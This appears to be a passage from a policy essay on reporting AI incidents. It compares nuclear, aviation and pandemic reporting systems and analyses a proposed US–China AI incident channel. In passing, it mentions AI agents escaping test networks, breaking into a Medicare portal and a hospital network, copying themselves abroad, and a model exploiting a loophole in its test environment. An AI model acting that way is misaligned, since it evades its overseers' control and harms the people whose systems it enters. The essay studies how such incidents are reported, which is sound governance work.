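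The notices to more than 100 organisations would make a much better sample than the handful of famous cases. OpenAI could publish four facts about each notice without naming the recipient: when the intrusion happened, when OpenAI recognised it, when OpenAI sent the notice, and whether the recipient had already detected the intrusion. Researchers could then calculate how long the company usually waits and how often victims discover an intrusion on their own. The second figure would be an estimate of the chance of independent detection, which nobody has yet been able to measure for AI.

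## Reports for containment and reports for learning

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was a containment report, although it arrived long after the agent had left. The six cases the company published six days later were learning reports. One agency needed the email so it could fix a flaw, while the six cases were for anyone who builds or studies AI models. Aviation and nuclear power have separate systems for these two tasks, partly because people have different reasons for withholding each kind of report.

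### What each report has to contain

In the hospital case, a containment report should include the technical details and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. A company that reports within hours will probably get some facts wrong, so it must be able to correct them later without penalty. It also needs to know exactly whom to call.

A learning report is for people the incident did not affect. An engineer at another developer wants to know whether anyone had noticed the gap in the test network before and why no alarm went off, and the honest answers may be embarrassing. A single report also has limited use, because one escape can be a fluke. Fifty reports that describe escapes in the same terms might show that most agents get out through the same kind of gap.

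Much of this material comes from near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries. It cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of the safety incidents that staff reported caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

| | Containment report | Learning report |
|---|---|---|
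| **Timing** | Within hours | After weeks or months |
| **Content** | Partial facts that the recipient can act on | Causes, including people's mistakes |
| **Recipient** | A named office | Everyone who runs similar systems |
| **What the sender gains** | Help with an incident still under way | Access to other people's reports, at best |
| **What the sender risks** | Blame and bans while anger is fresh | Exposure of capabilities, security weaknesses or trade secrets |

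### Why people withhold them

A containment report can bring help at once. For example, the hospital's technicians can tell the developer which servers the agent is still using. But the report also exposes the sender to blame at a time when ministers and journalists want a culprit and nobody knows how bad the damage is.

By the time a learning report is due, anger over the incident may have faded, but the sender has little to gain from writing it. The company already knows what went wrong, so most of the benefit goes to others, including its rivals. If the incident was a near miss, outsiders may not know there is anything to report, so a heavier penalty for concealment would make little difference. A system for collecting near misses therefore has to make reporting safer or offer something in return.

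A reporting system for learning can encourage developers to contribute by giving them access to each other's reports. Suppose that ten developers each have one instructive incident a year. Each candid report loses its author 4 points and gives each of the other nine developers 1 point. If all ten report, each gains 9 − 4 = 5. A developer that stays silent but still reads the other reports gains 9, so each has an incentive to stay silent. If only contributors may read the reports, a silent developer gains nothing and would do better by contributing.

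Confidentiality makes this exchange possible, because a developer that reports nothing could still read public reports. But the organisers must be able to tell a developer that is hiding incidents from one that had none. They may also end up excluding the company that most needs the lessons.

### Nuclear power: the IRS and WANO

Under the 1986 Convention, a state notifies other states of a radioactive release. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run a separate system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), to collect lessons from events at nuclear power plants. According to the IAEA, each country names authorised users, who submit reports and pass on those from abroad.

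The OECD's rules for the system call for detailed reports. A country that sends a shorter report first should follow up with the details. Participants should receive each report within three working days of its arrival. That would be far too slow to warn other countries about a radioactive cloud, but it is quick for sharing a lesson about a faulty valve.

The reports are normally classified "Restricted". Bilic Zabric and Zahradka explain that only organisations with a professional role in the nuclear industry may use the system, though these include regulators, manufacturers and universities. PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA International Reporting System* gives about 240 reports for 2012–2014, and PreventionWeb gives 246 for the next three years. With roughly 440 power reactors worldwide, that is about one report per reactor every five years. Countries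 are supposed to select events that others can learn from, so the low number doesn't show that they are hiding any, but it doesn't rule that out.

Plant operators founded their own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in May 1989. According to WANO's *Our history*, Chernobyl had made it clear that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". An accident anywhere could turn voters against nuclear power everywhere, so each operator had a selfish interest in the safety of the others. Most operators also don't compete for the same customers, so they lose less by sharing lessons. AI developers may suffer from each other's scandals too, but they compete for the same customers.

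The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) requires its members to report events that meet set criteria, and it sends teams of experts from other operators to inspect plants. The first team went to Paks in Hungary in 1992. These visits give WANO a way to respond when a plant reports nothing. Peter Prozesky of WANO told the EPRI Journal (2017) that some "silent" units still reported no events in a year. WANO examines how staff at those plants report problems and works with them to improve their reporting, rather than treating the lack of reports as good news.

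The visits are confidential, so a manager can admit that the staff skipped a check without the press reporting it. Confidentiality also means that outsiders have to take the results on trust. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, WANO claims that its members have become much more open with one another and report more events. A government that distrusts a nuclear plant across the border can't verify this, and the reports aren't meant to reassure it.

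Sharing a lesson also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. The designers told other plants with the same type of reactor but did not correct the flaw in time, and it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl three years later.

### Aviation: investigation without blame

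International aviation rules provide for both kinds of report after an accident. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. It must do this as quickly as possible, even if details are missing. Those countries can send representatives to the investigation, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The investigators should publish their final report within a year if they can. Prosecutors and courts can still hold their own inquiries.

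The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, cannot regulate or fine anyone. It lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim note that companies cooperate partly to gain access to the information. In a lawsuit for damages, lawyers can use the Board's factual findings but not its conclusions about the cause.

Findings that take a year to publish can come too late to prevent another accident. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and a second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after the same flight-control software activated when it should not have. The final report on the first crash appeared seven months after the second. Boeing and the American regulator had warned airlines within days of the first crash, but the warning did not prevent the second. When thousands of customers use the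 same product, a finding about its design may be as urgent as a warning.

Most errors in aviation never lead to a crash, and the United States collects reports of these through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its appeal to pilots is limited immunity:

1. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends an account of the error to NASA, the space agency, which doesn't regulate airlines.
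2. NASA removes the details that could identify the pilot and adds the account to a database.
3. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the error in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. It waives the penalty if the pilot proves that the report went in within ten days.

The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, which is roughly 40,000 a year, or about 500 times as many as the IRS receives. The comparison overstates ASRS's success, because ASRS accepts reports of minor slips from individuals, while governments choose what to send to the IRS.

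Immunity may not be the main reason for this success. American railways copied ASRS, including NASA's role, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim point out that the FAA involved the aviation industry in designing ASRS from an early stage.

They also doubt that AI developers would embrace such a scheme, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. Still, ASRS takes reports from individuals, and an engineer may want to report a problem that their company would rather keep quiet. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report an incident, but only within the company.

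### Indonesia's virus samples

In early 2007, Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than almost any other country. It continued to tell the WHO about new cases but stopped sending virus samples. Other countries needed the case reports to watch for a pandemic, and the samples to track how the virus was changing and to develop vaccines.

The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that the WHO's laboratories had passed an Indonesian strain to a foreign company, which used it to make a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to buy. Indonesia also may not have had to send samples at all, because the IHR require states to share information but don't clearly mention viruses.

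The WHO responded with offers instead of penalties. It promised to seek Indonesia's consent before giving its viruses to vaccine makers, and helped Indonesia and five other developing countries build up their own influenza vaccine production. Governments also agreed to work on an international vaccine stockpile. Indonesia then sent a few samples but did not resume regular sharing. In 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted a broader agreement. Companies that use the WHO's influenza network contribute money, and those that receive samples promise vaccines, medicines or technology in return. The agreement covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and governments were still arguing about a similar agreement for other diseases in 2026.

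The refusal gave Indonesia leverage, but it also slowed research on a virus that was killing mainly Indonesians. A country without leading AI developers could be in a similar position after an incident. A server in one of its hospitals might hold the best record of how an agent behaved, and the developer could use that record to improve a product it then sells back to the hospital. The country could reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as free access to the repaired system or help testing it.

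### Learning systems for AI

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and is meant to make incident reports comparable. Agarwal and Nene (2025) showed the need for it in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, which examined two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The two had only six data fields in common, and neither made it easy to judge how severe an incident had been.

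Neither database offered any incentive to report. Four named people had submitted about half of the cases in the AI Incident Database, and the reports came largely from American and British news outlets. A common format would make such cases easier to compare, but the reports would still lack the causes, because journalists seldom have a developer's logs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, treats incident response, incident reporting and information sharing as separate activities. In the hospital case, response would mean stopping the agent and helping to restore the server, reporting would mean telling the authorities, and information sharing would mean describing the gap in the test network to other developers. The Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.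 As in WANO, they can speak more freely because what they share isn't made public. But the founders are all American companies, so a lesson that one of them shares may never reach a Chinese developer.

India has proposed a national database of AI incidents. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) say that organisations should be able to report confidentially and "without the threat of penalties". People seeking a remedy for harm would use a separate channel to complain directly to the organisation that used the AI system. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only India had deliberately left out penalties. The database does not exist yet, and the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) lists it as a medium-term goal.

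The plan may use one database for too many purposes. It would hold classified intelligence about cyber-attacks and AI-generated disinformation as well as companies' reports, so researchers and foreign governments would probably see much less of it. The guidelines also suggest that police forces help work out how to use the reports to protect critical infrastructure, and a company might fear that the police would use its own report against it. A promise not to punish also gives companies little reason to report if they face little punishment anyway. American pilots value the waiver because the FAA can otherwise suspend their licences, but India has few penalties aimed specifically at AI companies.

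The nuclear industry avoided part of this problem by keeping security separate from safety. IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, a guide to learning from events at nuclear sites, leaves out security, mainly because some of the information may have to stay confidential. Separating the two would be difficult for AI. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, a full account of the developer's safety failure would also describe the hospital's security breach.

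### Can one channel serve both purposes?

A single channel has practical advantages, because the engineers who write the urgent warning usually also have the evidence about causes, and separate systems add paperwork. Wei and Heim cite American cyber-security, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. For serious AI incidents, they suggest that a phased reporting duty may be appropriate, with a short report soon after discovery and the details later.

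*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) goes further and proposes one system for the whole process. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write down why it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakens this argument would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours to a government agency, which would coordinate containment if necessary. The agency could then investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

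This would spread lessons without relying on anyone's generosity. But a developer would know that its first message could lead to an investigation and compulsory changes. The developer would also be the one judging whether an event had weakened its argument. Ortega's proposal also covers only models already in public use, so it would have missed the agent in the Medicare portal.

Wei and Heim find that systems that aim for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People won't learn much from a voluntary system run by a regulator if those with the best information expect a fine. This conclusion is about learning and punishment, not containment. The same office can handle both a warning and a later account of causes. But if either can also be used as evidence against its author, lawyers will want to check the warning before it is sent,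 delaying a message that should go out within the hour.

One office could therefore receive both kinds of report, provided that different rules govern how it uses them. It could pass a warning to the affected state immediately, and share the later analysis only with a restricted group and without the developer's name. It would also need a rule for when to release findings from the analysis as warnings. If investigators found that the hospital agent's behaviour came from a model that thousands of companies use, those companies would need a warning the same day.

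Separating the two kinds of report matters even more between states. State A might be willing to tell State B that an agent is in a hospital's network, but not to explain how its most capable model got there. If the agreement required both, State A might not report the incident at all.

### Does confidentiality protect negligence?

Victims and their lawyers have good reason to distrust confidential reporting. A company that ignored warnings about its test network could describe the failure in a protected report, share the lesson with its competitors and never answer to the hospital. Publicity and penalties can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. The reduction was 13 percent where states closed a loophole that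 had let some companies stay silent about stolen encrypted data even when the thieves had the key.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that a good scheme protects only the report. The FAA can still act on what it learns about an event from radar or air traffic controllers, and a pilot who causes an accident gets no immunity. Without protection there might also be less evidence, since Wei and Heim note that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. In a survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though their behavior may differ from their answers.

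This reply is weaker for AI than for aviation. The FAA has its own sources of evidence, while the only evidence of an AI incident may be in the developer's logs. If the law protected everything a developer submitted, it could also shield the facts of the incident. A better division, suggested by the American rule for crash investigations, could keep the developer's analysis of its mistakes confidential while leaving the logs and dates available to courts and regulators. Protection would then be strongest for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate.

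To get this protection, a developer would also have to warn anyone its system had harmed or left exposed. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have kept its analysis of the Medicare breach out of court, but the court could still have heard that OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August and told Services Australia four weeks later.

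## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government announced it in a single sentence. Neither announcement specifies which incidents count, who would report them, how quickly, or whether reporting is mandatory.

### What the two governments agreed

The idea of an emergency line for AI had already failed once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese leaders seemed serious about it when the two sides first discussed the technology's dangers in California in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the next year, though, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and steered the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser,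 thought that Beijing naturally suspects "a trap" in any American offer to limit a technology. The delegations also had different expertise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials.

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. At the Beijing summit in May, the two presidents agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). On 20 September, just after meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system. The AI talks took place during consultations on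 trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes its wording on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on 26 September with a list of eight results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the AI part in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to both governments' accounts, there will be a channel, but officials have described its purpose in several ways.

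| Date | Source | What the channel is for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | US proposal | AI incidents that could threaten national security |
| 25 September | White House fact sheet | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | Xinhua | "AI-related incidents" |
| 10 November | Bessent, in a speech in New York | Serious incidents |

Leaving out national security widened the channel on paper, but limiting it to "serious" incidents would narrow it again. That word comes from a Reuters paraphrase of the speech, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so it is hardly a formal threshold.

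"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respects the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. So the two governments use different names for the technology they plan to warn each other about, and neither has published a definition of an incident.

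It was also unclear what a notification would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A week after the announcement, Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). The September agreement therefore seems to have settled that there will be a channel but not how it will work.

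The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

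Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks includes this. By late November, there seemed to be no public information about a separate meeting of officials on the incident channel, or about what would trigger its use, who would operate it or what deadlines would apply.

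### The IAPS design

The most detailed public design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. After the May summit, Karson and Koh set out provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They argue that existing communication lines are too slow for AI incidents, lack technical experts and agreed procedures, and tend to fail when relations worsen. Each feature of their design addresses one of these faults or makes the channel easier to agree on.

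| Feature | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two members only | Both lead in AI, and more members would bring delay and other political disputes |
| Voluntary messages | Neither side accepts an enforceable duty or gives the other an advantage |
| Technical facts only | Disputes over blame, intelligence and AI policy stay out |
| Regular use | Staff stay in practice between emergencies |
| No attacks attributed to a state | The channel deals with risks that both sides share |
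| Civilian hosts | Political crises disrupt military links more easily |
| Formal status, with renewal | Both governments keep investing in it |

Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. An agent that shut down hospitals across a province would qualify, but a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would not. Paul Triolo expects a much lower threshold. He told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

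Limiting the channel to technical facts prevents arguments and also gives the recipient something to check. The most valuable message the channel could carry is that an intrusion was an accident, but a government that had launched an attack would want to send the same message, so the recipient has little reason to believe the claim alone. It can, however, check whether the listed addresses match its own records and whether the agent stops when the caller promises to switch it off. An attacker could also stop the agent to make its story believable, but it would have to give up the attack.

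The exclusion of state attacks is harder to apply. If either side used the channel to make accusations, the other would soon stop answering, and both sides have many grievances. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. But nobody knows in the first hours whether an intrusion is an attack. If state B has already blamed state A in public, a strict reading of the exclusion would prevent A from using the channel to explain what happened, when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. The exclusion should therefore apply to accusations, but not to a state's own account of what its companies' systems have done.

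Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. Pairing diplomats with technical staff on both sides would avoid repeating the mismatch in Switzerland. In the actual talks, however, a Treasury Secretary and a vice-premier responsible for the economy have discussed AI alongside tariffs. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. A channel that was part of the trade talks would be easy to withhold in such a dispute.

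### Other designs

In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls for named contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures to help the two sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The IAPS design leaves intentions out. Sun's version suits an intrusion that looks like an attack, because the victim most wants to know whether the other government intended it. It also requires a contact who can speak for that government, which a duty engineer can't do.

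Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A channel could combine the two ideas by letting technicians open every case and requiring them to pass certain kinds of incident straight to their superiors.

The Korea Times opinion article *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) proposes direct channels between companies and researchers. These would reach the people who have the logs and avoid two of the offices where a warning can get stuck. They would suit learning reports better than containment reports, because a company can explain how its agent escaped but can't assure the Chinese government that the Pentagon had nothing to do with it. Lawyers for rival companies might also object to the contact.

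### How earlier lines performed

Karson and Koh give four examples of problems with the existing hotlines. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

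In the two older cases, the caller had the right number and wanted to talk, and the event was already known, but Chinese leaders did not take the call. They may not yet have agreed on a position, or may have thought that answering would look like accepting an excuse. Most thinking about notification, including the formal models, concerns whether the state with the information will send it, but the hotline record suggests that an angry government may also refuse to receive it.

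A channel for written messages would avoid part of this problem, since a message can arrive even if nobody wants to talk. The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers already exchange written notifications, and Karson and Koh mention the State Department's experience running the American center. Regular use, such as a test message from each office every Monday, should also help, because both offices would quickly notice if the line failed and their staff would have dealt with each other before the first emergency.

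Civilian hosts may not protect an AI channel from being suspended in a political dispute. China responded to Pelosi's visit by cancelling several military dialogues, but it also suspended civilian talks on climate change and cooperation against drug trafficking. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated the earlier AI dialogue largely as a way to stabilise the relationship, while Washington saw it as a specialised tool for managing risk. If Beijing values an AI channel as a sign of good relations, it has a reason to suspend the channel when relations worsen.

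The Defense Telephone Link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. In the hospital case, the laboratory was running again after two days, so the first call could have come just as the repairs ended. This is a pure coordination failure and the easiest fault to fix, because an office staffed day and night would be enough.

### Do both sides want to use it?

Karson and Koh think the channel is feasible if both governments see roughly the same risks, because neither could then demand concessions for taking part. They point to Xi's warnings about "technological loss of control" and to concern about Mythos in both countries. Later events add some support. China's September safety framework warns that AI's development could accelerate beyond human control. On *The Axios Show*, Bessent mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Brown reports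 that Bessent thought the case had helped Beijing realise how powerful the technology is.

Other evidence suggests that the two sides' views still differ. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worries American companies, and Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as fearmongering. After the September summit, China's foreign minister spoke of preventing AI's "misuse and abuse", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That phrase describes criminal use of AI better than it describes a model escaping its developer, though in November Xi did speak of keeping AI under human control.

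American interest in talks may also depend on the United States being ahead in AI. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said he did not think there would be talks if China led the race. If American developers have the most advanced systems, the United States may have more to report than to learn, like the state in the models that loses from an even exchange.

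Both governments could sincerely want the channel and still not use it for a particular incident. Signing the agreement brought both presidents credit and had few drawbacks, but each notification has drawbacks of its own. The table gives a rough guess at how either government would treat six kinds of incident.

| Incident | Gain from notifying | Risk of notifying | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
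| A company's agent breaks into the other country's power grid | Avoids retaliation for a supposed attack | Claims for compensation | Notify |
| An agent copies itself to servers in the other country | Help in shutting it down | Embarrassment | Notify |
| A terrorist group uses a model to work on a pathogen | Help in stopping a shared enemy | Exposure of intelligence sources | Notify, with few details |
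| Criminals steal a model's weights | Help in tracing them | The rival looks for the weights too | Notify late |
| A safety researcher finds a weakness in a widely used model | Protection for users abroad | The rival uses the weakness first | Hide until repaired |
| A secret programme loses control of its model | Little, if the model stays inside | Exposure of the programme and its capabilities | Hide |

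The power grid case is close to ideal for a voluntary line. The state probably gains more by avoiding retaliation than it loses by admitting the accident, so it would notify the other government even if it were certain that nobody could trace the agent. This holds only if the other government believes the message, which is why the checkable details matter.

Stolen weights also seem like a shared problem, but they are more awkward to report. If Washington tells Beijing that a gang has the weights of a leading American model, it also tells Chinese intelligence that someone may have them for sale. American officials would probably try to recover the weights first and notify China only once copies were circulating freely, when the warning would be much less useful. If they suspected the thieves of working for China, they wouldn't use the channel at all.

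A weakness in a widely used model raises a similar dilemma, which affects the two countries differently. American companies mostly keep their leading models on their own servers, where they can fix a fault for every user at once. China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, and nobody can recall the copies, so a warning about such a model would stay useful to attackers for longer. But outsiders can test a published model themselves. An American company, Frontier Security, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment. China may gain little from hiding faults that American researchers are likely to find anyway.

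The secret programme is at the other extreme. Suppose disclosure would do a government 30 points of harm, help would be worth 2 points, and a binding treaty would add a 5-point penalty for concealment. The government would notify only if it put the chance of detection at 80 percent or more. Silence breaks no promise under a voluntary channel, and if that removes the penalty, the cut-off rises to 93 percent. The chance of detecting an accident inside a classified laboratory is presumably far below either figure, so a binding treaty would achieve little more than a voluntary channel.

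### What each government would have to know first

The channel can carry only what the two governments know. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put this problem ahead of any question about the channel itself. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to report to a regulator and sets no deadlines. The new federal Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting mechanisms but can't enforce its recommendations.

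The US government would also need people who can judge what a company tells them. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The American centre has the smaller budget even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

China's government has far more power over its companies than the US government does, but it has no comparable centre. Oversight is divided among the Cyberspace Administration, two ministries, the national planning commission and other bodies. A company's report could reach one of them and go no further, much as early news of SARS stayed in a provincial office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders'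 support produces "a channel rather than a process".

Even a perfect reporting law in China could miss incidents involving Chinese models, because anyone can run a published model on their own computers, leaving the developer with no logs of what it does. If a firm in Brazil loses control of an agent built on Kimi, Moonshot AI may know no more about it than the victim does, and Beijing and Washington may not be the first to hear of it.

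Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel anyway because waiting for mature rules could take too long. Both can be developed at the same time. But if the channel opens before domestic reports exist, a government that expects a call may draw the wrong conclusion when none comes.

Suppose that state B's analysts would normally put the chance that an unexplained intrusion from state A was deliberate at 30 percent. With the channel in place, they expect A to call about nine out of ten accidents and never about an attack. If no call comes, they should raise their estimate to 81 percent. But if A's government hears of only two accidents in ten from its companies, the correct figure is 35 percent. A channel meant to prevent misunderstandings could therefore make one more likely, unless each side knows how little the other's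 government hears from its companies.

### Is a voluntary line worth having?

Supporters of a voluntary line can point out that nothing stronger is available. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. States that have been party to the IHR for two decades refused penalties even after a pandemic. A binding duty that neither side could verify would also invite cheating, and each discovered breach would give someone a reason to end the arrangement. A voluntary line can still handle accidents that both sides want to explain, including some of the most dangerous. It requires little of either government, and officials who have exchanged minor warnings for a few years would find it easier to agree on something stricter.

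Critics can reply that governments won't use the channel when a warning matters most. If a secret project loses control of a model that later escapes, other countries may be able to prepare only in the first days, and a voluntary channel gives the government no new reason to warn them in time. As in the repeated game, years of prompt messages about minor accidents wouldn't show how either side would behave then. Politicians may also cite the channel as proof that they have dealt with the danger. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the competition itself will change little, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

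The critics are probably right about secret programmes, which is a reason not to rely on the channel to report incidents in them. The channel would still be worth having for other incidents, such as a stray AI agent found in a power grid. Its value would depend on whether the two governments use it for accidents they can admit and keep looking by their own means for those they would conceal.

The voluntary line would be considerably more useful if each side promised to answer questions within 24 hours, as states must when the WHO asks them to verify a rumour. Each side would remain free to decide whether to send a warning. State B could then ask whether an agent in its networks came from a company in state A. "We don't know yet, and we are asking our developers" would be an acceptable first answer. That answer would stop B from treating ignorance as guilt and give A's government a reason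 to call its companies that day, and if A answered falsely, there would be a record of it.

To keep the questions from being used for spying, each side could ask only about activity it had seen in its own systems and would have to include some evidence. The promise would not reveal an accident that stayed inside a secret laboratory. An angry government could still ignore the message, as China ignored the calls in 1999, but it would be breaking a specific promise, which the September agreement, as published, does not contain.
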